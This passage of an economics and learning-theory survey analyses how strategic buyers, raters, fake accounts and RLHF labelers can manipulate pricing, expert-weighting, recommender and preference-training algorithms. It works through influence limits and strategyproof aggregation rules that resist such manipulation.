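1. With a small probability $\rho$, the seller uses the bid for learning. She decides this in secret after the buyer has bid, and otherwise ignores the bid when setting later prices.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$, she posts a random price instead of the one her algorithm recommends.

A misreport can raise a buyer's later gains by at most about $2\rho\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because it matters only if the seller uses the bid. The random prices make it costly now. If a buyer bids $x$ away from his value, a random price falls between the two with probability about $x$, and he then loses $x/2$ on average, either by missing a good purchase or by making a bad one. His expected loss is about $\varepsilon x^2/2$, so he won't misreport by more than about

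$$x=\sqrt{\frac{4\rho\gamma}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The seller can make this as small as she likes by lowering $\rho$. Her regret then has one part proportional to $\varepsilon T$, which comes from the random prices and other approximations, and another that grows with $\sqrt T$ and the square root of the effective horizon.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proof sets $\rho$ to about one in 200 million, so the seller would almost never learn from a bid. The value is this small partly because the proof's constants are loose. But ignoring bids is also inherently slower than waiting, because it shrinks the buyer's later gain only in proportion to $\rho$, while a delay shrinks it exponentially in its length.

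Huh and Kandasamy also prove that even with truthful buyers, no fast algorithm of this type can bring average regret to zero for general features unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. So the part of regret proportional to $\varepsilon T$ does not come only from strategic behaviour.

### Why patience hurts here and not with experts

Even experts who don't discount future payoffs stay nearly honest when the learner uses multiplicative weights with a small learning rate, but a buyer who doesn't discount leaves the falling-price seller with almost no revenue.

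Experts and buyers differ in how a lie affects their later rounds. An expert who misreports lowers his expected score, which hurts him in every later round, apart from small effects of the curve that turns scores into weights. A buyer who refuses a good price loses something now but gets a lower price in every later round. The more patient he is, the more those rounds are worth to him, and the longer he is willing to refuse.

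The buyer also controls all the evidence the seller sees. In the two-buyer argument, the high-value buyer copies the low-value one, and the seller cannot tell them apart. An expert who believes 0.7 can also copy one who believes 0.5, but his report is then scored against the events as a forecast of 0.5. This protection assumes that the expert wants only to be selected. If he cares about what the learner does with his report, as some raters do, his position is closer to the buyer's.

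Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study manipulation that is limited by a budget rather than by impatience. A leader estimates a follower's private type from noisy observations of his actions and uses the estimate to set his incentives. The follower wants her estimate to be wrong, and for one choice of the costs, he does best if she believes his type is about 2.7 times its true value. He doesn't discount, but the total squared distance between his actions and his myopic best responses can't exceed the budget $C_T$.

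The leader's best achievable regret is then of order

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,T\}\}.$$

A budget below order $\log T$ does not change this rate. Above that, regret grows in proportion to the budget until it becomes linear in $T$. The proof again uses imitation. If the leader could tell two similar types apart accurately, one of them would gain by acting like the other.

A leader who sticks to a given learning rule can sometimes do better when the follower manipulates more. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the rule itself biases her estimates, and the follower's attempts to mislead her happen to reduce that bias. Her regret therefore falls at first as his manipulation budget grows, and rises only when the budget gets larger.

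Pricing is also an unusually hard case because every cent the seller gains on a sale is a cent the buyer loses. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) studies Stackelberg games in general, where the leader and follower discount equally. In the worst case the leader can't profit from learning, as with pricing, but she can learn effectively in most games, even against a follower who knows the whole game and plans ahead.

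## Raters who earn weight and then spend it

A rater may want weight because it lets him push the learner's output in a direction he prefers, whereas the forecasters in the earlier sections wanted it for its own sake or for the fee that came with it. A restaurant owner, for example, might review other restaurants accurately for a year and then use his standing to praise his own. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies when people become credible by consistently giving accurate information, and when they benefit from exploiting that credibility.

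### What a push costs

The following model is an original calculation, not a published result. A learner takes a weighted average of its raters' reports, and one rater has weight $w$. If he shifts his report by $\delta$ from his belief, the output moves by $w\delta$. Each unit of movement is worth $B$ to him, so he immediately gains $Bw\delta$.

He pays for it in weight. Under the Weighted-Score Update of Freeman and colleagues with quadratic loss, the shift adds $\delta^2$ to his expected loss and lowers his next weight by $\eta w(1-w)\delta^2$ on average. Assume that this weight stays lost and that each unit of weight is worth $V$ to him in every later round. With discount factor $\gamma$, the later rounds add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ rounds at today's value, so his net gain is

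$$Bw\delta-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,V\eta\,w(1-w)\,\delta^2 .$$

The gain is linear in the shift and the cost is quadratic, so some shift always pays. The best one is

$$\delta^*=\frac{B(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma V\eta(1-w)} .$$

The table uses $w=\eta=0.1$ and $B/V=0.1$, so moving the output from 0 to 1 once is worth a tenth as much to the rater as holding all the weight for one round.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Best shift | Movement of the output |
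|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.062 | 0.0062 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

Patience makes this rater more honest because he benefits from his push first and bears the loss later, whereas the patient buyer gave something up first and gained later.

Because of the factor $1-w$, a rater with weight 0.9 shifts his report nine times as far as a rater with weight 0.1, and moves the output 81 times as far. The update compares his loss with an average that consists mostly of his own loss, so a bad report lowers his weight only slightly. Someone who owns 90 of 100 equally weighted accounts is in this position from the first round.

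### A known last round

If the rater doesn't discount but knows when the game ends, the number of rounds left, $n$, replaces $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. In the example his best shift is then $0.56/n$, which is 0.0056 with 100 rounds left, 0.056 with ten and 0.56 with one. In the last round nothing deters him, so he reports whatever moves the output furthest.

If he believes 0.5 in every round of a 100-round game, no shift can exceed 0.5. His shifts then add up to about 3.3, with about 60% of that total in the last ten rounds.

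A learner can weaken this effect by making the end unpredictable. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, the 99% chance that the game continues plays the role of $\gamma$. The rater then shifts by 0.0056 every round, or about 0.56 in total over a game that lasts 100 rounds on average. This doesn't work on a rater who plans his own last round, such as one who intends to sell his account next week.

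### When influence is the only reward

A ratio of $B/V=0.1$ suits a rater who also gets fees or standing from his weight. If weight is worth something to him only because of the pushes it allows, $V$ depends on how hard he will push later. To work this out, suppose his weight is small, so that $1-w$ is close to 1, and that he is exactly as accurate as the others when he is honest. Let $v$ be the total value to him of one unit of weight. Each round he gains $B\delta$ per unit of weight and keeps a share $1-\eta\delta^2$ of it, so

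$$v=B\delta+\gamma v(1-\eta\delta^2),$$

and the shift that makes $v$ largest is

$$\delta^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\eta}} .$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, his shift is 0.32, more than 50 times the shift in the table. With $\gamma=0.9$, the formula gives more than 1, so he always reports the extreme he prefers. His shift stays below 0.1 only if his effective horizon is about 1,000 rounds or more. $B$ cancels because it multiplies both his immediate gain and his later loss.

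A rater who is better than the others can also earn weight. If his honest reports lose $g$ less per round than the others' average, the expression under the root falls by $g$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $g=0.05$, he shifts by 0.23, and his weight stays almost constant because he loses about as much weight by shifting as he gains by being better. With $g=0.08$, he shifts by 0.14 and his weight grows by 0.6% a round. Once $g$ exceeds about 0.1, his weight under honest reporting grows faster than he discounts the future. He then reports almost honestly until his weight is too large to grow much further, and then starts to spend it.

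### The learning rate pulls both ways

Under multiplicative weights, an expert who wants only to be selected stays within $\eta/2$ of his belief, which favours a small $\eta$. But a small $\eta$ also means that an expert loses little weight when he pushes. For small $\eta$ the weight lost is nearly the same under both updates, so one table can show both effects. The table uses a rater with $\gamma=0.99$, $w=0.1$ and $B/V=0.1$.

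| Learning rate | Largest misreport by an expert who wants only weight | Shift by a rater who spends weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0056 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.56 |

A learner that may face either kind does best with $\eta$ near 0.034, where both numbers are about 0.017. It can't find this value without knowing how patient the rater is and how much he wants to move the output.

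The learning rate that minimises the regret bound is usually smaller than that. With ten experts it is 0.015 for 10,000 rounds and 0.0015 for a million. If the rater's discount factor stays the same, his shift rises from 0.037 to 0.37, so he is less honest in the longer game. A rater who doesn't discount is more honest, because the number of rounds left grows faster than the learning rate shrinks. In the million-round game he shifts by more than 0.1 only in about the last 370 rounds.

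### Where the approximations fail

The formula doesn't account for the limits of the scale. A rater who believes 0.7 can't shift upwards by 0.56, so for impatient raters the result only means that they report an extreme.

The size of a weight loss also changes as the rater's weight changes, because the loss roughly persists as a change in his odds. If he loses a little weight at $w=0.1$, the loss is 2.8 times its original size when he later reaches 0.5, back to its original size at 0.9, and about a ninth of it at 0.99. A rater who expects to dominate soon therefore has less to lose than the formula assumes.

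The model also requires an outcome that the rater can't influence. If a high predicted rating makes people like a film more, a rater who pushes the prediction up also makes his own rating more accurate. Where no outcome exists, as when a language model is trained on people's preferences, the quadratic penalty must have another source.

Finally, many raters care about a decision rather than every small movement of the output. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast probability of rain is above 0.5 and pays the forecaster by quadratic score, and that a booking is worth 0.01 to him on the same scale. He then reports just over 0.5 whenever he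 believes the probability is between 0.4 and 0.5, and reports honestly otherwise.

Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the forecaster's gain from the decision from his pay, so that pay and gain together form a proper score. If the mayor knows each possible gain only to within an interval of width $u$, the forecaster can gain at most $2u$ by lying, and his report stays within $\sqrt{4u/m}$ of his belief, where $m$ measures how sharply the score penalizes errors. The penalty needs to be sharp only near the thresholds where her decision changes. A learner could correct a rater's weight in the same way, but it would need information on which way the rater wants to push and how strongly.

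Knowing about the motive also helps in prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, found that if everyone knows that one participant gains from the price itself, he can often win the others' trust by making a costly trade, and the price then reflects everyone's information. He can't win their trust this way if they are unsure whether he has such a motive and the motive would be large.

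A rater with $V=0$ doesn't care about his weight, so the threat of losing it doesn't deter him. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider the market version of this rater, a manipulator who wants to raise the predicted probability and doesn't mind losing money. They propose limiting how far the price may move at a time. But a fixed limit restrains well-informed traders as much as manipulators, so it would be better if the limit depended on a trader's record.

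### The influence limiter

In 2007, Resnick and Sami of the University of Michigan published an algorithm with limits of this kind for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. They summarise it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They were concerned with sites like Digg, an article recommender on which companies could pay for votes, and with attackers who create many fake accounts.

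The designer chooses a number of fake accounts $n$ and a tolerated amount of damage $c$. For each target user, the algorithm gives every rater a reputation $R$, which starts at $c/n$. When a rater rates an item, the following happens.

1. The recommender computes the prediction $p$ it would make for the target user if it took the new rating fully into account.
2. It moves from its current prediction $q$ only a fraction $\beta$ of the way to $p$, where $\beta$ is $R$ or 1, whichever is smaller.
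3. If the target user later rates the item, the rater's reputation changes by $\beta$ times the loss of $q$ minus the loss of $p$.

Suppose a rater has reputation 0.2, the current prediction $q$ is 0.5, and her rating would move it to $p = 0.9$. The limiter moves it only to 0.58. If the target likes the item, the quadratic loss is 0.25 for $q$ and 0.01 for $p$, and her reputation rises to 0.248. If the target dislikes it, the loss is 0.25 for $q$ and 0.81 for $p$, and her reputation falls to 0.088. A rater who repeats the recommender's current prediction gains no reputation.

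Her rating affects only the loss of $p$, since $q$ and $\beta$ are fixed before she rates. With a proper loss, she therefore does best to rate honestly if she wants the most influence on the next item.

An attacker doesn't mind losing reputation, so the algorithm has to limit the damage he can do with it. Losses are between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is at most the rater's reputation $R$, so no reputation can fall below zero. If the loss is convex, moving a fraction $\beta$ of the way to a bad prediction raises the loss by at most $\beta$ times the difference between the two predictions' losses, and the rater loses exactly that much reputation. Over any number of items, the damage he does minus the good he does is therefore at most his starting reputation, $c/n$. If he controls $n$ accounts, their total net damage is at most $c$.

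The accounts can't get around this by working together. If one account spoils a prediction so that another can correct it, the second gains no more reputation than the first loses. With $n=1{,}000$ and $c=0.1$, each account starts with a reputation of 0.0001, so if they all rate the same item, they move its prediction less than a tenth of the way to their target.

### Why patience doesn't help the attacker

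The bound holds after every item and for every sequence of ratings, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's discount factor or on when he stops. He may rate accurately for years before he starts doing damage, but the damage can't exceed the benefit he has already provided by more than $c/n$. This is true even if he knows which round is the last. But under the Weighted-Score Update, the damage a rater does in the last round need not be offset by any earlier benefit.

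Even with the limiter, a rater who has lowered the recommender's total loss by 5 can later make five of its predictions completely wrong. The harm offsets the earlier benefit only if the items matter equally. A camera seller could earn reputation by rating memory cards and then use it to promote his own expensive camera. The recommender could weight each loss by the item's importance, if that importance were known.

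The bound also counts only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction. A rating may do more harm later, because the recommender uses it to interpret other people's ratings. For example, an attacker might make an honest rater's taste look opposite to the target's, so that her next good rating moves the prediction the wrong way and she loses reputation. Resnick and Sami left such attacks as an open problem. They consider the danger greater than in prediction markets because recommenders usually run well-known algorithms, which make it easy for an attacker to work out how his rating will change later predictions.

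### What honest newcomers lose

The limiter can't tell an honest newcomer from a fake account, so it ignores most of what she says at first. Suppose each of her ratings would lower the loss by a small amount $d$ if the recommender took it fully into account. While her reputation is below 1, each rating multiplies it by $1+d$. It has to grow from $c/n$ to 1, which takes about $\ln(n/c)/d$ ratings, and the improvement lost on the way adds up to

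$$\int_{c/n}^{1}\frac{1-R}{R}\,dR=\ln\frac nc-1+\frac cn .$$

With $n=1{,}000$, $c=0.1$ and $d=0.01$, she needs about 920 ratings, and the recommender forgoes a total improvement of 8.2. Protecting against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand raises these figures to about 1,600 ratings and 15.1. This calculation assumes all her ratings help equally. Resnick and Sami prove a bound of the same order, $\log(n/c)$, in a model that measures how informative a rater is.

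In a second paper, from 2008, they prove that no algorithm with the same protection can do better than this order in the worst case. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Until a rater has rated many items, nobody can reliably distinguish her from such an attacker, so any limit on the attacker's influence also limits hers. A recommender that is safe against an unlimited number of fake accounts must therefore ignore every rater.

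Regret combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit lost by ignoring good advice. Resnick and Sami measure the two separately and give priority to limiting the harm, because they expect attackers to lose interest once they can do little damage. With 10,000 rounds and 1,000 experts, the regret bound for the Weighted-Score Update is about 526, but the bound doesn't show how much of that regret an attacker could cause.

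### Later systems

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) extends protection of this kind to communities in which the same two users rarely meet twice. When two users meet, each decides whether to interact with the other, and payoffs are noisy. A central algorithm keeps a probability of interaction for every pair, starting at 1, and uses online learning to raise or lower it as payoffs come in.

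Any group of users who follow the protocol earns a total payoff close to what they would have earned by dealing only with one another. If each user has $k$ meetings on average, each dishonest user reduces the group's total payoff by at most order $k^{2/3}$ times the largest possible payoff. For any protocol, there are cases in which the loss is of order $\sqrt k$. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 100 and about 32 for $k=1{,}000$. The loss grows with use, while the limiter's bound of $c/n$ per account does not, but the loss also includes the good interactions that the group misses while it identifies the dishonest users. The protocol assumes that users can verify identities, and Christiano notes that it does not guarantee that following it is in honest users' interest.

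*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) also finds a loss to honest users. It simulates a network where anyone can publish and new identities are easy to create. Taking the minimum of several reputation signals lowers the rank of fake-account networks, collusion rings and floods of generated papers once they exceed a small scale, but it also weakens the correlation between rank and quality for honest accounts. The simulations use synthetic data, and in them the system can rarely determine whether a criticism was justified because the evidence is seldom available. The influence limiter has the same difficulty with any item that the target user never rates.

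## Labelers who steer a language model trained online on their preferences

The influence limiter can evaluate a rater only if the target user later rates the same item. Developers of language models also collect ratings, but usually no later event shows which rating was right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward model, which scores answers so as to predict these choices, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. In online training this cycle repeats, for example every week, and the updated language model writes the next pairs of answers. A labeler's choice this week therefore affects both how the model answers and which answers the labeler compares next week.

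### One round of training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a single round in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of $k$ labelers compares a fixed set of answer pairs, and the developer trains the model once. A labeler values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness, and wants the trained model to give the answers he values most. The developer wants to maximize social welfare, the average value over all labelers. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by answering as if he had different tastes, whatever the others do.

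Existing methods fail this test. Suppose labeler 1 values only the first of two features and labeler 2 values only the second. Answer A has ½ of each feature, while answer B has ¾ of the first and none of the second. If both labelers report honestly, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model gives A and labeler 1 gets 0.5. If labeler 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature as much as he likes the first, A's reported total falls to 0.5. The model then gives B, so labeler 1 gets 0.75 and labeler 2 gets nothing.

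A labeler who can only pick between two answers can still exaggerate, because the usual statistical model of such choices, Bradley–Terry, infers a stronger preference from more consistent choices. If a labeler who would honestly pick A 60% of the time instead picks it 95% of the time, the reward model estimates the preference as about seven times as strong as it is.

One exaggerating labeler can do great damage when the others' preferences are mild. Suppose nine labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of $\frac19$ each, and a tenth cares only about another feature. Answer A is almost perfectly accurate. Answer B scores 0.01 on the tenth labeler's feature, zero on accuracy, and high on a third feature that nobody cares about. If the tenth labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with the largest weight allowed, B narrowly wins. He gains 0.01, and the others lose all of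 A's accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic labeler can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare.

A strategyproof method prevents this, but with $k$ labelers, any such method must do $k$ times worse than the optimal policy in the worst case. The proof relies on a classical theorem about voting. With three or more options, a rule that never rewards lying must follow one voter's favourite, choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeler, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, while any favourite has a total value of only about 1. Any of many answers could be the compromise, so a pair fixed in advance probably won't include it.

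If no answer has negative value for any labeler, drawing one labeler at random and training only on his preferences does no worse than this limit. Each labeler has a $1/k$ chance of getting his favourite answer, so the expected total value is at least $1/k$ of the best possible.

The voting theorem applies only when there are at least three mutually exclusive options. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the developer can set each feature of the answers independently, so each feature is a choice between more and less. Their algorithm estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median for every feature and trains on the medians, using cautious estimates where there is little data. A labeler who likes long answers gains nothing by exaggerating, because he is already on that side of the median. But estimation errors can still change the sign of a median,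 so with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per labeler, he can gain up to the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, get similar protection by letting labelers vote on each question that the model will face. The vote counts which of two answers a labeler prefers but not how strongly, so a lukewarm majority beats a minority that cares a great deal. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the developer already knows the reported preferences exactly, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate them from noisy choices.

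### Weighting labelers over many rounds

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) applies expert-advice methods to repeated training. Its model has $N$ labelers and $T$ rounds, and every labeler starts with a weight of 1. Each round runs as follows.

1. The current language model writes two answers to each of $m$ prompts.
2. For each pair, a labeler has a private probability that the first answer is the better one. He reports a probability, which need not be the same. Neither the developer nor the other labelers know his private number.
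3. The developer averages the reports, using the labelers' weights, and trains the model on the averages.
4. Customers use the model, and the developer learns from their experience which answer in each pair they prefer.
5. The developer multiplies each labeler's weight by $1-\alpha\ell$, where $\ell$ is his average quadratic loss over the $m$ prompts and $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

A labeler chooses his reports to maximise the sum of his weights over all $T$ rounds. Like the total-selection expert, he has a long-run payoff without discounting, but his payoff uses raw weights, whereas his influence on the model depends on his share of the total weight. Hao and Duan prove that such a labeler is honest at any horizon. The proof works for the same reason as for raw weights in general, so we learn little from it about labelers who want influence.

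For a labeler who cares about his share, step 5 is ordinary multiplicative weights, under which even a myopic expert shades his reports, though only slightly here. With five labelers, 100 rounds and 50 prompts per round, the recommended $\alpha$ is about 0.12, and one prompt can change a labeler's factor by at most $\alpha/50$. If he treats the prompts as independent and his rivals' reports as fixed, direct calculation shows that his best report is within about 0.002 of his belief, whichever later rounds he cares about. His near-honesty at every horizon follows from the earlier argument about small learning rates.

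Hao and Duan prove that regret is at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. With five labelers and 100 rounds, this bound is about 27, or 0.27 per round. A developer who always guessed 0.5 would lose 0.25 per round. With 100 labelers, the bound falls to 0.1 per round only after about 2,070 rounds, or 40 years of weekly updates. Actual regret may be much lower than the bound.

Their simulations use Reddit posts, with language-model summaries as the answers to compare, and generate the labelers' preferences and the customers' choices at random. With five labelers, the weights come to follow the labelers' accuracy. With 100, regret per round falls towards zero, but it stays well above zero if the developer takes the plain average or the median of the reports. Because the simulations contain no human labelers, they test the regret claim but not whether people would answer honestly.

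Taking the median of the labelers' reports protects the developer in Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, but it fails in Hao and Duan's model. Hao and Duan's labelers want the developer to select their own report, so under a median rule they all try to guess the middle report and may settle on any common number. Kleine Buening and colleagues' labelers want a model that suits them, and an honest report moves the median toward their preference as far as any report can. Whether a rule elicits honest reports therefore depends on what the labelers want, even when they all look equally far ahead.

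### When no outcome arrives

Hao and Duan can score labelers because they assume that customers reveal the better answer. This scoring rewards labelers for forecasting customers' preferences well. Suppose 60% of customers prefer the shorter of two answers, and a labeler strongly prefers the longer one. His expected loss is 0.24 if he reports 0.6 for the shorter answer, and 0.49 if he reports his own taste as 0.1. Hao and Duan avoid this conflict by assuming that each labeler's private preference is also his belief about what customers will prefer. In practice, a labeler with unusual tastes has to choose between reporting them and keeping his weight in the algorithm.

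Whether this is a fault depends on why the developer asks for labelers' preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labelers who apply the designers' own judgment, labelers who provide evidence about some fact, and labelers who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Designers could score the first kind by checking a sample of the answers themselves, and evidence about a fact is close to a forecast. But if a labeler has authority to decide, their preference is part of what the developer wants to know, and there is nothing to score it against.

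Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an opinion on the spot when labeling, instead of reporting one they already held. For 18.6% of prompts in their data, removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. An incentive to report one's belief can have little effect on labelers who had no settled belief before being asked.

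Developers can also score labelers by showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to those who prefer the better model's answers, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes. This catches careless labelers, but a strategic labeler could choose the better answer whenever quality is the only difference and still push his view on the few topics he cares about.

Another approach, peer prediction, asks several people the same question and pays each according to how his answer compares with the others'. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the ways to elicit honest subjective judgments when nobody can observe the truth. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), a principal hires people to label images over $T$ rounds and never learns the true labels. She starts with payments that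 keep honesty optimal under a wide range of assumptions about how the labelers' observations are related. As reports come in, she estimates how they are related and lowers the payments. Honesty remains optimal with high probability, and her extra cost is of order $N\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

Their labelers care only about the current round's payment. A forward-looking labeler might accept a lower payment now to mislead the principal's estimate and earn more later, as a patient buyer refuses a good price in the hope of a better one. Their labelers also want only money. If a labeler wanted to change the model, the payments would have to outweigh that motive.

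### Labelers who want a particular model

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labelers care more about the trained model than about intermediate estimates of preferences. Hao and Duan also describe labelers as wanting to pull the model towards their own preferences, but their formal payoff includes only weight. If labelers use weight to steer the model, they first gain it and then give it up to steer, like the raters in the previous section.

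When many topics are pooled into one score, a labeler loses little weight by misreporting on one of them. Suppose that in Hao and Duan's setting, with five labelers and 50 prompts per round, a labeler wants to influence one topic, which comes up in one prompt each round. He believes 0.5 on that prompt and always reports 1. This adds 0.25 to his expected loss on the prompt but only 0.005 to his average loss, so his weight falls by about 0.06% per round relative to honest reporting. After 100 rounds he has lost about 6% of his weight, and with a fifth of the total weight, he has moved the average on his topic by about 0.1 in every round. A developer could keep separate weights for each topic, but then each weight would be based on far fewer comparisons.

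### Answers that change later questions

An election takes place whatever the forecasters report. In online training, the answers that labelers compare come from a model that their earlier choices have shaped. Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer, A and B, equally often, and most labelers are indifferent. In each round, the developer draws pairs of answers, keeps the one that labelers choose and retrains the model on the chosen answers. If $p$ is the share of A and labelers choose A over B with probability $q$, the next share is

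$$p+p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

A group that raises $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6 for five rounds raises the share of A from 50% to about 74%. If the group then leaves and the other labelers are still indifferent, $q$ returns to 0.5 but the share stays at 74%. At that share, 39% of pairs contain both kinds of answer, down from 50%, so the developer collects less evidence about how labelers compare the two.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, study a richer setting in which a model's owner and the public take turns selecting the outputs for the next round of training. If the two sides share some favourite answers, only those survive in the long run. If they share none, only the owner's favourites survive, and the public's choices determine which ones. The surviving answers keep their starting proportions relative to one another. Falahati and colleagues assume that both sides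 select according to fixed tastes and never misreport them, so these proportions persist because of the training loop itself.

Patience affects a labeler's honesty differently when his influence on the model persists. In the earlier model of a rater who gives up weight to move the output, each push lasted one round, and patience made him more honest because the loss of weight came later. Suppose instead that a fraction $\rho$ of each push carries over from each round of training to the next. With discount factor $\gamma$, a push is then worth $1/(1-\gamma\rho)$ times as much to him as one that lasts a single round, and his best shift grows by the same factor. The table uses the same values as before, a weight and learning rate of 0.1 and $B/V=0.1$. Both the table and the earlier model are original calculations.

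| Discount factor | Shift if a push lasts one round | Shift if 10% fades each round | Shift if it never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.062 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.0056 | 0.051 | 0.56 |
| 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.0055 | 0.56 |

If a labeler's influence on the model never fades, patience hardly restrains him, because both the gain and the loss from steering it last. How quickly later training erases his influence may therefore matter as much as how long he stays.

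A rule that is strategyproof in a single round can also stop being so when rounds are linked. A labeler who prefers A to B today may still choose B if training on B will lead to later answers that he likes better than either. The median algorithm's guarantee also depends on how well a labeler's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that a labeler can't influence this coverage in their setting, because the comparisons are fixed in advance, but in online training his choices help determine which comparisons come next.

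Steering the questions can also pay for a single user of a recommender. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, considers an algorithm that maximises the time people spend on its recommendations. A user finds item $a$ tempting but gets a higher reward from item $b$. She can accept $a$ for ever, or refuse it now, get nothing this round and receive $b$ afterwards. When other users' habits lead the algorithm to recommend $a$ by default, refusing pays only if her effective horizon exceeds

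$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)},$$

where $r$ is the reward from each item. With rewards of 1 and 0.8, the threshold is five interactions. A small button for showing disinterest, which costs the user 0.1 to press, lowers it to 3.5 if people spend twice as long on $a$ as on $b$. Her refusals overstate her dislike of $a$, yet they get her what she really wants, so a strategic response can sometimes help the algorithm serve a user. Shirali assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves, so it has only to work out which type she is.

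### How long labelers stay

No source seems to have measured labelers' horizons, so the following comparison is inference from the models.

A crowd worker who labels for one day leaves before the next weekly update, so changing the weight on his labels can't reward or punish him. If he earns a fixed fee per comparison, he gains more by answering quickly than by steering the model. If he does care about the model, he is in the single-round game, where taking a median or a vote on each question protects the developer but weighting labelers does not.

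Turnover also creates a problem when weights can only fall. In Hao and Duan's setting with $\alpha=0.12$, a labeler with an average loss of 0.2 has a weight of about 0.09 after 100 rounds. A newcomer who started at 1 would have 11 times as much influence as this veteran, so the veteran would gain by quitting and registering again. Hao and Duan's model has a fixed set of labelers, so the problem doesn't arise there. A developer could start newcomers at the current average weight or lower.

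A permanent contractor who has a 2% chance of leaving each week and doesn't otherwise discount has an effective horizon of 50 weeks. With the values in the table above, his best shift is about 0.011 if a push lasts one round and 0.096 if 10% of it fades each week. He probably cares most about keeping the contract, so if the company judges him by agreement with its reviewers, he has a reason to report what they expect. He also has time to learn how the system responds. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing labelers the current model's behaviour between rounds so that they judge it correctly, and notes that this may also show them how their preferences influence training. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), labelers become strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers.

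An organised group, such as an advocacy organisation whose members sign up as labelers, can outlast any of its members, so its effective horizon is that of the organisation. It may hardly discount the future until a date it cares about, such as an election. It can build up weight on several accounts and use it on one topic just before that date. Delaying the effect of labels works against impatient buyers but would do little against a group that can wait.

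A group of labelers can also manipulate rules that no single labeler can. Suppose three labelers vote on whether a model should use humour and whether it should use technical language. Each labeler values having each feature as follows, and values leaving it out at the negative of that number.

| Labeler | Humour | Technical language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 |

If the labelers vote honestly, both features lose by two votes to one. Labelers 1 and 2 get −2 each and labeler 3 gets 6. If labelers 1 and 2 also vote for each other's feature, both features win. They each get 2, labeler 3 gets −6, and the total falls from 2 to −2. Like Carol and Dan's bargain, this vote trade requires a contract or repeated dealings, which an organisation can provide.

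Research from 2025 and 2026 covers only parts of this situation. Kleine Buening and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues study a single decision, Han and colleagues assume labelers who don't look ahead, and Falahati and colleagues leave out misreporting. Shirali models forward-looking users, but each steers her own recommendations, not a model shared with everyone else.

No experiment with people seems to have varied how long labelers expect to stay. The human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* found that a single video of a system's behaviour shifted people's preferences significantly, but the video changed their beliefs about the system, not how long they expected to stay. Shirali cites earlier empirical evidence that users of recommenders act strategically. To test the effect of expected stay, an experimenter could hire people to label answers on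 a topic they care about, and tell half of them that they will return for ten sessions with the retrained model and the rest that they won't return. The experimenter could then compare both groups' answers with preferences they gave privately beforehand.
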